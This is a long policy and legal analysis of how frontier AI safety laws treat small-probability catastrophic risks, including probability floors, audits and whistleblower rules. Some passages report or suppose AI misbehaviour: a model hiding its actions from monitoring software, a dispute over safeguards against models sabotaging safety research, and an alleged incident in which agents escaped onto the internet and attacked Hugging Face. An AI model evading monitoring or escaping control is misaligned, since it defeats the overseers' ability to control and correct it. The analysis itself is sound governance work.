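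The formula gives the outcome steadily less weight as P(O) falls, but the weight never suddenly drops to zero. Adler also considers people who reject this kind of sum and think in terms of rights. If someone plays Russian roulette with you for thrills, using a bomb with a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding, and it kills you, that person has surely wronged you despite the tiny odds. The odds are the same as in Case B. A developer would answer that its model, unlike the bomb, does people some good. Adler replies to this kind of point that benefits justify an exception for useful activities, whereas a floor would also excuse useless ones.

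The remaining defence of a floor is that officials have limited time, and a floor spares them from analysing trivial risks. A 1 in a trillion chance of 51 deaths has an expected loss of about a twentieth of a cent if each life is valued at $10 million, which is less than the cost of a minute of an official's time. Adler considers this the best available defence of floors but warns that no one has a reliable method for choosing among them, because finding out whether a full analysis is worthwhile can require doing it. The defence is weak for the developer in Case B, which has already done the analysis and found an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

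### What a floor commits its supporters to

Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that a tiny chance of a large enough gain can be better than a certain modest one, and defends this uncomfortable position on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. Harris's *Summary* gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can either buy mosquito nets that will probably save a life, or fund computer simulations of brains that might let valuable life continue indefinitely but are probably physically impossible. A fanatic funds the simulations if the possible gain is large enough.

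Beckstead and Thomas make the most useful argument for this view, although they don't endorse it. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years at a slightly lower chance. After 50,000 trades, you have a less than 1 in 10^21 chance of an unimaginably long life, and you die shortly afterwards.

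The same chain connects Case A to Case B. Start with 60 deaths at 1 in 1,000, and at each step make the incident ten times less likely but 64 times deadlier:

- 3,840 deaths at 1 in 10,000;
- about 246,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000;
- about 15.7 million deaths at 1 in 1 million;
- about one billion deaths at 1 in 10 million, which is Case B.

Anyone who thinks every step makes the risk worse has to agree that Case B is worse than Case A. A regulator with a floor of one in a million has to refuse the last step, and so gives full weight to the 15.7 million deaths and none to the billion. Beckstead and Thomas use much smaller steps, which makes refusing any particular one look even less reasonable. They identify three ways to respond, all unattractive:

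- Accept every trade, which they call recklessness and others call fanaticism.
- Refuse a trade somewhere, however much larger the stakes become for a tiny change in the odds. They call this timidity.
- Accept that A can be worse than B, and B worse than C, without A being worse than C. A regulator who reasoned this way could not rank risks for a single safety budget.

A floor is a timid rule, and it gives its oddest results near the cut-off. If the floor were 1 in 1,000,000, a billion deaths at a probability of 1 in 1,000,001 would count for nothing, while 51 deaths at 1 in 999,999 would count in full. Wilkinson also objects to this sensitivity to tiny differences in probability.

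Capping how bad an outcome can be avoids the cliff but creates other problems. If a law treated every death after the ten millionth as adding almost nothing, a regulator applying it would see little difference between an outbreak that killed ten million people and one that killed a billion. Wilkinson adds that timid views can make today's choices depend on remote events, including what happened in ancient Egypt. With a cap on total harm, for example, a new disaster would count for less if past suffering had already brought the total close to the cap.

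Fanaticism has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it makes any chance of an infinite loss outweigh every finite one. It can also settle a decision even when the regulator thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose a regulator is 99 per cent sure that Case B should be ignored and 1 per cent sure that expected loss is the right test. If the regulator averages the two views, Case B has a weight of 1 death a year (1 per cent of 100) and Case A has 0.06, so Case B still outweighs Case A by a factor of about 17.

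But the chain soon ends if only living people count, because the next step after Case B would need 64 billion deaths, eight times the world's population. A law that counts only deaths among living people can judge risks by expected loss without reaching the philosophers' worst examples, though it would still give weight to chances of one in many billions.

### How the unit decides the answer

A rule with a probability floor can also ignore a death that is certain to happen. Suppose a machine will kill one person chosen at random from ten million. Each person's chance of dying is one in ten million, so a rule that ignores chances below one in a million, applied to each person separately, ignores the risk to all of them. Lundgren and Stefánsson's *Against the de minimis principle* argues that such a rule must either ignore risks like this or be too demanding for ordinary people with limited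 information to use. Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues similarly that when every outcome of a lottery is improbable, someone has to decide which small chances to ignore, and that some ways of doing so bring back the fanatical results.

The table applies a floor of one in a million to different units.

| Unit | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one hour | About 1 in 9 million: ignored | About 1 in 88 billion: ignored |
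| One model, one year | 1 in 1,000: counts | 1 in 10 million: ignored |
| One model, ten years | About 1 in 100: counts | About 1 in 1 million: at the floor |
| Twenty such models, one year | About 1 in 50: counts | About 1 in 500,000: counts |
| One person's chance of dying, one year | 1 in 133 billion: ignored | 1 in 80 million: ignored |

The last row assumes that everyone in a world of eight billion people is equally exposed. Many of the American cut-offs use risk per person, and by that measure both cases are small enough to ignore. In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, Adler argues that regulators should instead use a measure that reflects how many people are exposed. In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen points out that ignoring small chances person by person can give a different answer from ignoring them for the population as a whole.

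A regulator can prevent most of this manipulation by changing the floor along with the unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a shorter period or a narrower set of scenarios needs a stricter limit because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. By that logic, a floor of one in a million a year becomes about 1 in 8.8 billion an hour, and Case A counts under either floor.

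The number of models to count is harder to settle. The row for twenty models assumes that each one attracts different attackers. If the same few groups could use any of them, adding nineteen models might barely raise the risk. But a court that excuses one developer because a 1 in 10 million chance is too small also excuses every developer in the same position. Pruss (2022) suggests ignoring small chances at the level of whole policies rather than individual decisions, since chances that are negligible once can add up when they recur. A court's ruling is a policy in this sense, so the relevant chance is the combined risk from all the models the ruling would cover.

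None of the laws specifies a period. They do give some guidance on the other units:

- SB 1047 and New York's first text asked about the release of a particular model.
- The three enacted state laws refer to a developer's work on "a frontier model". That favours one model at a time, though California's codes generally read the singular as including the plural.
- The EU's Article 55 refers to risks from general-purpose "models", and the Code of Practice requires a decision on each model's overall risk.
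- The FRONTIER Act compares a model's benefits with its own risks. Its six-monthly reports set how often someone checks, not the period over which to measure the chance.

The American definitions set how much harm a "single incident" must cause, but that requirement doesn't restrict which scenarios' probabilities an assessor may add together. A sensible default is to add the probabilities of all scenarios for one model over one year, and to give a second total for the model's expected time on the market.

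### The Benzene ruling

The best-known American example of a court reading a minimum probability into a safety law is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case. OSHA had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. It assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and that employers should reduce exposure as far as feasible. The statute called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment, but set no minimum probability of harm.

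The US Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for four of the nine justices that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, so OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a significant risk. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water could not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly inhaling petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal. He added that OSHA did not need to calculate an exact probability and could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Justice William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on the separate ground that Congress had delegated too much power to the agency.

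The risk in the opinion's water example seems negligible because the odds are for a single drink. About 227 million people lived in the United States in 1980, and if each of them took four or five drinks a day, roughly one person would die every day. Someone who drank that much for 75 years would face lifetime odds of death of around 1 in 8,000.

A developer in Case B would quote the opinion because "material" resembles "significant" and, in factors of ten, 1 in 10 million is closer to the opinion's one in a billion than to its one in a thousand. But the opinion's odds are one person's chance of death, while the figure in Case B is the chance of an event that kills a billion people. A court that measured risk per person, as the Benzene opinion did, would get 1 in 80 million for Case B and 1 in 133 billion for Case A, and would dismiss both. It could hardly do that under laws that define catastrophic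 risk by the number of people hurt in one incident. Adler writes in *Risk, Death and Harm* that the ruling also encouraged regulators to focus on "frequentist" risk, such as the death rate among people with a given exposure, a practice he thinks has no normative basis.

Stevens also worried that OSHA could impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit. The same worry applies when an agency wants to withdraw a model, so the ruling would be most useful to a developer challenging an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. It is much less relevant to a duty to describe a risk in a published framework, because complying costs little. The principle that a court may infer a threshold from a general word like "safe" would apply to any of the American texts, although state judges need not follow it. The one-in-a-thousand figure would not carry over, because Stevens offered it only as an example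 of a risk that plainly qualifies.

A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Court held that the same statute did not require OSHA to weigh costs against benefits when it limited workers' exposure to cotton dust. A law can therefore require a risk to be significant without also requiring regulators to weigh the costs and benefits of reducing it.

### Numerical limits proposed for AI

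Other industries publish figures for how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Most such figures are limits, which require an operator to reduce any risk above them. A limit is also a floor only if the regulator ignores every risk below it.

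Koessler and colleagues report that the yearly chance regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, the risk of such an accident is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and acceptable below 1 in 1 million. Between those limits, a regulator can require the operator to keep reducing the risk until the next safeguard would cost grossly more than it was worth.

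If those limits are adjusted to keep the expected loss the same, an accident killing 60 people is unacceptable above 1 in 600 a year and acceptable below 1 in 60,000. Case A, at 1 in 1,000, falls between the two limits. For a billion deaths, the upper limit falls to 1 in 10 billion a year, and Case B is 1,000 times more likely than that. Nobody designed these limits for a billion deaths, so the calculation shows only what applying them consistently would require.

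According to *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million a year and concludes that the acceptable chance of human extinction from AI must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that range allows an expected loss of between 8 and 80 deaths a year. Case B's expected loss of 100 deaths is above the top of that range, though its probability is the same as Russell's starting figure for a meltdown. Russell's proposal is based on analogy rather than calculation, and someone who cared about future generations would want a much lower figure for extinction.

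Most other work on risk limits for AI proposes a method rather than a number. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk limits and use them to choose capability thresholds. They say these limits should inform decisions to release a model but not determine them, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers eventually express their risk tolerance as probability times severity. Until developers can do that, it recommends that they describe the harm in a scenario and assign it a numerical probability.

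Developers have been slow to do either. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the companies' current safety frameworks to that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at 0 per cent on whether it states a fully quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework described severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries but gave no probability for any particular risk.

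Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive minimum standards that every company could share. For cyberattacks, they assumed $500 billion a year in worldwide damage without AI and estimated how much a model able to complete a simulated network attack would add. Keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what a public release gives them. They stress that the inputs are illustrative guesses and acknowledge that their total covers a whole year, while SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, so they give no limit for Case A or Case B.

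### A procedure, and the result under each law

The safest approach for an assessor is to screen risks by the quality of the evidence and by expected loss, and to apply a bare probability floor only if the law clearly contains one. In practice:

1. Combine all the scenarios in which the model could cause a qualifying incident, and state the chance per year and over its time on the market.
2. Add an allowance for the chance that the analysis is wrong.
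3. Set aside any scenario with a step that nobody can support with tests, past incidents or reasoned expert judgement. Give the missing evidence as the reason, not the low probability.
4. Check whether the law has a floor. If its words support two readings and it requires only assessment and disclosure, count the risk, because including it by mistake costs little.
5. Weigh the cost of a precaution or the model's benefits only if the law calls for it, and hold claimed benefits to the same standard of evidence as harms.
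6. Record the figure, the unit, the period and the reading of the law, so that someone else can challenge each one.

In Case B, the yearly chance is 1 in 10 million before any allowance for error, and the evidence is assumed to be adequate. The table shows the next steps, with the model's own contribution to the risk taken as given and each life valued at $10 million.

| Text | Is severity capped? | Is burden or benefit weighed? | Is there a floor in the text? | Can it be read fanatically? | Case A | Case B |
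|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Burden, including the loss of the model | No | Yes, though foreseeability and proof limit it | Counts if 60 deaths are "mass casualties"; justifies up to $600,000 a year | Counts; justifies up to $1 billion a year |
| New York, June 2025 (repealed) | No | Burden, most likely | No figure, but an attack had to be a "probable consequence" | With difficulty, for the same reason | Outside: fewer than 100 casualties | Doubtful; a court might have dismissed it on causation |
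| California SB 53 and New York, March 2026 | Not expressly, but the floor reading ignores size above 50 | No | Disputed: "material" | Yes, if a court multiplies mechanically | Counts: assess and describe | Probably counts |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | No | Disputed, with a somewhat stronger case for a floor | As California | Counts, with a yearly audit from 2028 | Less certain than in California |
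| EU AI Act and Code | No | Measures must be proportionate; benefits are not part of the Code's acceptance test | No, but the risk can't be purely hypothetical | Not easily | Signatories must assess it; their own criteria decide whether it is acceptable | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No | Benefits, for very large developers | Disputed, but the weighing is an argument against a high one | Yes, for benefits as well as harms | Counts; almost any commercial model passes | Probably counts; fails unless benefits exceed $1 billion a year |

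Case A counts under every text whose severity threshold it meets, so the choice between a probability floor and expected loss hardly affects it. No text clearly excludes Case B because of its probability alone. The remaining federal proposals have no settled wording to test.

### Wording for a legislature

A legislature that wanted a floor could write:

> A risk is not material if the probability that the developer's frontier models, taken together, will materially contribute to such an incident in any 12-month period is less than one in one million.

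This wording specifies the unit and the period, and "taken together" prevents a developer from dividing the risk among its models. It would still exclude Case B for a developer with one such model. The floor could exclude up to 8,000 expected deaths a year for each developer, which is the floor multiplied by the world's population. A developer whose estimate is just above the floor would also have a strong incentive to find a slightly lower one, a problem Koessler and colleagues expect with any numerical limit.

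Lowering the floor reduces that loss. A floor of one in a billion would exclude at most 8 expected deaths a year, and Case B would count. But almost nobody can tell one in a billion from one in 100 million, so parties would argue over numbers they couldn't distinguish from the evidence. The lower floor would also do little to shorten reports, because it would exclude so few risks.

A sliding test avoids a single cut-off:

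> A risk is material if the probability of the incident in any 12-month period, multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause, exceeds 0.01.

Both cases pass easily, at 0.06 and 100. A 1 in 500 billion chance of killing everyone alive would also pass, so this option is the closest to the fanatical reading. The option omits serious injuries and property damage, and a legislature that added them would have to decide how many injuries or dollars equal one death.

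If the legislature wanted no floor, it could write:

> A low probability alone does not make a risk immaterial. A risk is material only if evidence about the model, its safeguards or its likely users supports each step that would lead to the harm.

Case B counts under this wording, and the mugger's story does not. The wording is weaker on new dangers. A model that escaped human control in a new way might leave little evidence for some steps until it was too late, and a developer could use the second sentence to leave that risk out. Courts would also have to judge technical evidence without a number to guide them. In a disclosure law, the wording would probably make some reports longer. In a law that can stop a release, the legislature would need to add a test that weighs the harm against what would be lost by stopping the release. Otherwise, a single well-supported chance of 1 in 10 million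 could keep a valuable model off the market.

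## Checking a developer's judgement

An employee of the developer will usually be the first to decide that a risk like Case B is too unlikely to count. The three enacted state laws give outsiders several ways to test that decision afterwards, but do not require an official to approve it. Only each state's attorney general can sue for penalties over false statements, missed reports or failures to follow a framework.

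| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one occurred |
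| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |

### When a statement about a small probability is false

In AGORA's copy, SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. It also bans large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and New York and Illinois copied the rules and the exemption. A California State Assembly analysis from September 2025 lists the exemption among the changes legislators made to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

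The penalty applies only to large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about Case B would break the law in all three states but would not face this fine.

A probability is hard to prove false. Neither an attack in the first year nor a decade without one would show whether an estimate of 1 in 10 million was right. State courts could judge such an estimate by the reasoning the US Supreme Court applied to securities law in *Omnicare* (2015). The Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it turns out to be mistaken, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion.

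Suppose one team at the developer puts Case B's yearly chance at 1 in 10 million and a second team puts it at 1 in 100,000. The company publishes the first figure as "our estimate" and doesn't mention the second. The published statement is literally true, but it leaves out an estimate 100 times higher, and the company would struggle to call that good faith. If the second team finished its estimate a month after publication, the exemption would still protect the original statement, though it probably wouldn't cover the company repeating it later.

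The exemption requires both honesty and reasonable care, so an officer who sincerely believes a figure that nobody checked does not qualify. It also covers only statements. Failing to comply with a framework is a separate violation, and none of the three laws has a good-faith exemption for it. A company that honestly misreads its own framework could therefore avoid a fine for claiming to have followed it but still be fined for the breach.

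### What state officials can see

California requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Legislators took these assessments out of the public reports and made the summaries confidential. Internal use can be riskier than public use because staff may test a model without the safeguards customers get. A developer in Case B couldn't simply reuse its figure of 1 in 10 million for such a model, since that figure depends on the safeguards.

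The office receives only a summary, and the act gives it no express power to demand the full assessment or reject its conclusion. If a developer wrote "no catastrophic risk identified", officials would have no number to question. The attorney general can investigate further and subpoena documents. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must keep the redacted information for five years. They have good reason to redact the method of a biological attack, but less reason to redact its estimated likelihood, which would help an attacker very little.

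New York's new office has more control. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer needs the office's agreement to send summaries on a schedule other than every three months. The office can pass the summaries to other agencies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. It can also write rules that require further reporting, so it could ask for the assessment behind each summary, including the estimate and the evidence for it.

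A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. The statement covers the company's owners and contact details, and it isn't a safety licence that the office can withhold because it doubts the company's risk estimate.

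### What an Illinois auditor has to review

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds no such requirement in California or New York. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted text omits the requirement.

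Descriptions of the Illinois requirement as a "compliance audit" suggest that the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework. The Illinois General Assembly's text is wider. The auditor must examine compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the same section contains the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. In Case B, that raises three questions:

1. Did the developer carry out the assessment that its framework promises? The auditor clearly has to check this.
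2. Do its public statements match its files? The auditor should check this too, because a company that publishes 1 in 10 million and conceals 1 in 100,000 has breached the section.
3. Is 1 in 10 million correct? The law doesn't ask the auditor for an independent estimate. The auditor only needs to consider whether the developer had a reasonable basis for its own.

The auditor's report must cover substantial compliance, material deviations and internal controls, but it doesn't have to include an opinion on how dangerous the model is. A developer could therefore argue that the auditor's job is narrower. That is a good argument against making the auditor redo the forecast, but the section still contains the false-statement rule.

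The auditor also can't avoid the dispute over "material". The section requires a framework for managing catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so a company that uses a narrower definition could follow its own framework perfectly and still fail to comply. An auditor who accepted the company's definition without comparing it to the statute would only be confirming that the company had consistently followed a framework that leaves out Case B.

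The law gives auditors access to unredacted documents and all other materials they reasonably need. It forbids fees that depend on the audit's result and any financial interest between the auditor and the developer. But the developer chooses and hires an auditor every year, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason not to press a disagreement about a probability. The law doesn't penalize a developer for receiving a bad audit. The developer must publish the report with redactions and send a copy to the state, which gives the attorney general a starting point for a case. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, outside bodies would judge whether safeguards were adequate.

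### Likelihood words in the neighbouring provisions

The state laws use other words for likelihood in their rules on whistleblowers and incidents, and some of those rules do not require a finding about probability.

| Provision | Test | What it asks about probability | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing about danger | "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | More than the definition of catastrophic risk does | Uncertain |
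| Whistleblowing about a violation | Reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law | Nothing | Covered if the developer misled the public |
| Incident: a model deceives its developer | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Whether the risk is higher | Depends on the reading |
| Incident: stolen model weights or loss of control | Death or bodily injury | Nothing | Covered only after someone is hurt |
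| 24-hour warning about an incident | "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" | Whether harm is close; one victim is enough | Not covered until an incident occurs |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. New York lacks the two whistleblower provisions but has the other three.

An employee who reports Case B as a danger can describe it specifically, because the model, the weapon and the safeguards are all known. Showing that the danger is "substantial" is harder. A company would argue that a probability of 1 in 10 million is not substantial, and the employee would answer that the danger is to a billion people. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger is substantial, which is easier to show than the danger itself.

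The second route is safer because nobody has to decide how small a chance is substantial. The employee can report a violation if the company has published a misleading estimate or skipped an assessment that its framework requires. In California, an employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. The Illinois General Assembly's text has the same two routes but leaves out this rule about proof.

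These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California removed contractors from the bill, so an outside tester who found the flaw in Case B's safeguards would not be covered.

The deception trigger depends on what counts as a "materially increased" risk. Suppose a model hides its actions from monitoring software during ordinary use, and the developer concludes that this doubles the chance of Case B to 1 in 5 million. That is a large relative increase but an absolute increase of only 1 in 10 million, which still adds 100 expected deaths a year. With a floor of one in a million, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk existed before or after the deception, so nothing increased. A court should be reluctant to accept this argument, because it would let the developer delay the report until the chance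 had grown another fivefold.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company might claim that it had discovered nothing while its staff were still debating the probability. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a long internal debate is a weaker excuse for reporting late.

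### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

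OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said that the extra safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that the model hadn't shown such autonomy in testing. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

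Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

The dispute was about what OpenAI's framework required, and taking a side did not require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. If OpenAI's reading is right, no breach occurred. If a court agreed with Calvin, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might protect its statements about compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to comply. If the safety report changed the framework's meaning, the company might also have had to publish the amended framework and a justification within 30 days.

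The standard of proof matters more when probabilities are small. OpenAI's governance framework describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company can't rule that out. For autonomy, however, the company relied on tests that found no sign of the ability. An imperfect test can find no sign of an ability without ruling it out, so the two approaches can give opposite answers for the same model.

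The attorney general's office told *Fortune* that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. It had apparently brought no public case over the model by early December 2026.

### The suits of November 2026

California's first major case against a frontier developer concerns a different event. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than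 80 times during testing.

The state served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but doesn't mention SB 53.

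Those laws have practical advantages for the state. A court can order a company to stop a nuisance, while the enforcement section of SB 53 provides only for penalties. The state also doesn't need to show a risk to more than 50 people under them. But the allegations overlap with SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, and the unfair competition law covers business practices that break other statutes. A judge in such a case could therefore still have to interpret SB 53.

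The attack also exposes a gap in incident reporting. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report most of the 80 or more losses of control, unless a model deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, or the harm amounted to a catastrophic risk coming true. An assessor would need to know about these near misses to estimate a small probability of catastrophe.

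Four non-profits filed a separate suit that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

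Like Hubinger's forecast, Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole rather than a particular model, and the warning to investors is about how large losses could be, not how likely they are. The quotations are more useful as evidence of what the companies foresee. A developer that tells investors its losses could exceed what insurers can cover will find it hard to convince a regulator that nobody could have expected harm on that scale.

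### Two common errors

A false floor is a definition that a company uses to get rid of an awkward risk. Imagine a framework that calls a risk material only if it is "reasonably likely to occur while the model is available". Case B disappears, but so does Case A, since a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to only about 1 in 100 over ten years. A definition that excludes a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 60 people is almost certainly too narrow. Other signs are:

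- the definition adds a word that the statute doesn't use, such as "likely" or "credible";
- the company adopted it after seeing an estimate that it excludes;
- the period is very short, such as a day;
- internal documents discuss the risk at length, but the public report leaves it out.

A developer that adopts the floor reading of "material" in good faith should choose the minimum probability and the time period before it sees the risk estimate. An auditor can check this by comparing the date of the document that sets them with the date of the document that reports the estimate.

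A false floor in a company's framework also affects its later reports. California requires the company's transparency report to summarise the assessments made under that framework. If the framework's definitions exclude Case B, there may be no assessment of it to summarise, and the report can look complete without one.

Over-reading is the opposite mistake, in which the company lists every disaster anyone can imagine without ranking them. Each entry says something "could" happen, gives no probability or evidence, and is followed by the same paragraph about safeguards. The list grows with each new model. If a company with 200 such scenarios divided a $2 million review budget equally, it would spend $10,000 on each, so a scenario with no evidence behind it would get as much as Case B.

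None of the state laws expressly forbids a long list of scenarios. A list could still mislead if the company was seriously worried about one scenario and buried it among 199 others. The company would fix this by ranking the scenarios by expected loss and strength of evidence, and adding a short note on each one it set aside.

A company can make both errors in the same document by listing 200 scenarios and dismissing each as remote without adding up their chances.

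### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents.

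A more detailed framework is easier to verify, but it also exposes the company to more penalties because it contains more promises the company can break. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could encourage companies to write vaguely. But vague wording gives them only limited protection, because an ambiguous condition can lead to complaints and leave a court to decide what it meant.

For small probabilities, the most useful details in a company's framework are about how it decides, and they would help much more than another fifty pages of scenarios. Besides how it interprets "material" and which unit and period it uses, the company should state what evidence it needs before setting a risk aside and who makes the final decision. An auditor could then check how the company handled Case B without knowing how to make a pathogen.

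California doesn't clearly require any of these details, though New York could require them by rule. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to go further and let agencies set standards that companies must meet, including minimum safety measures. A standard for reporting small probabilities would be a modest start, since the agency wouldn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable.
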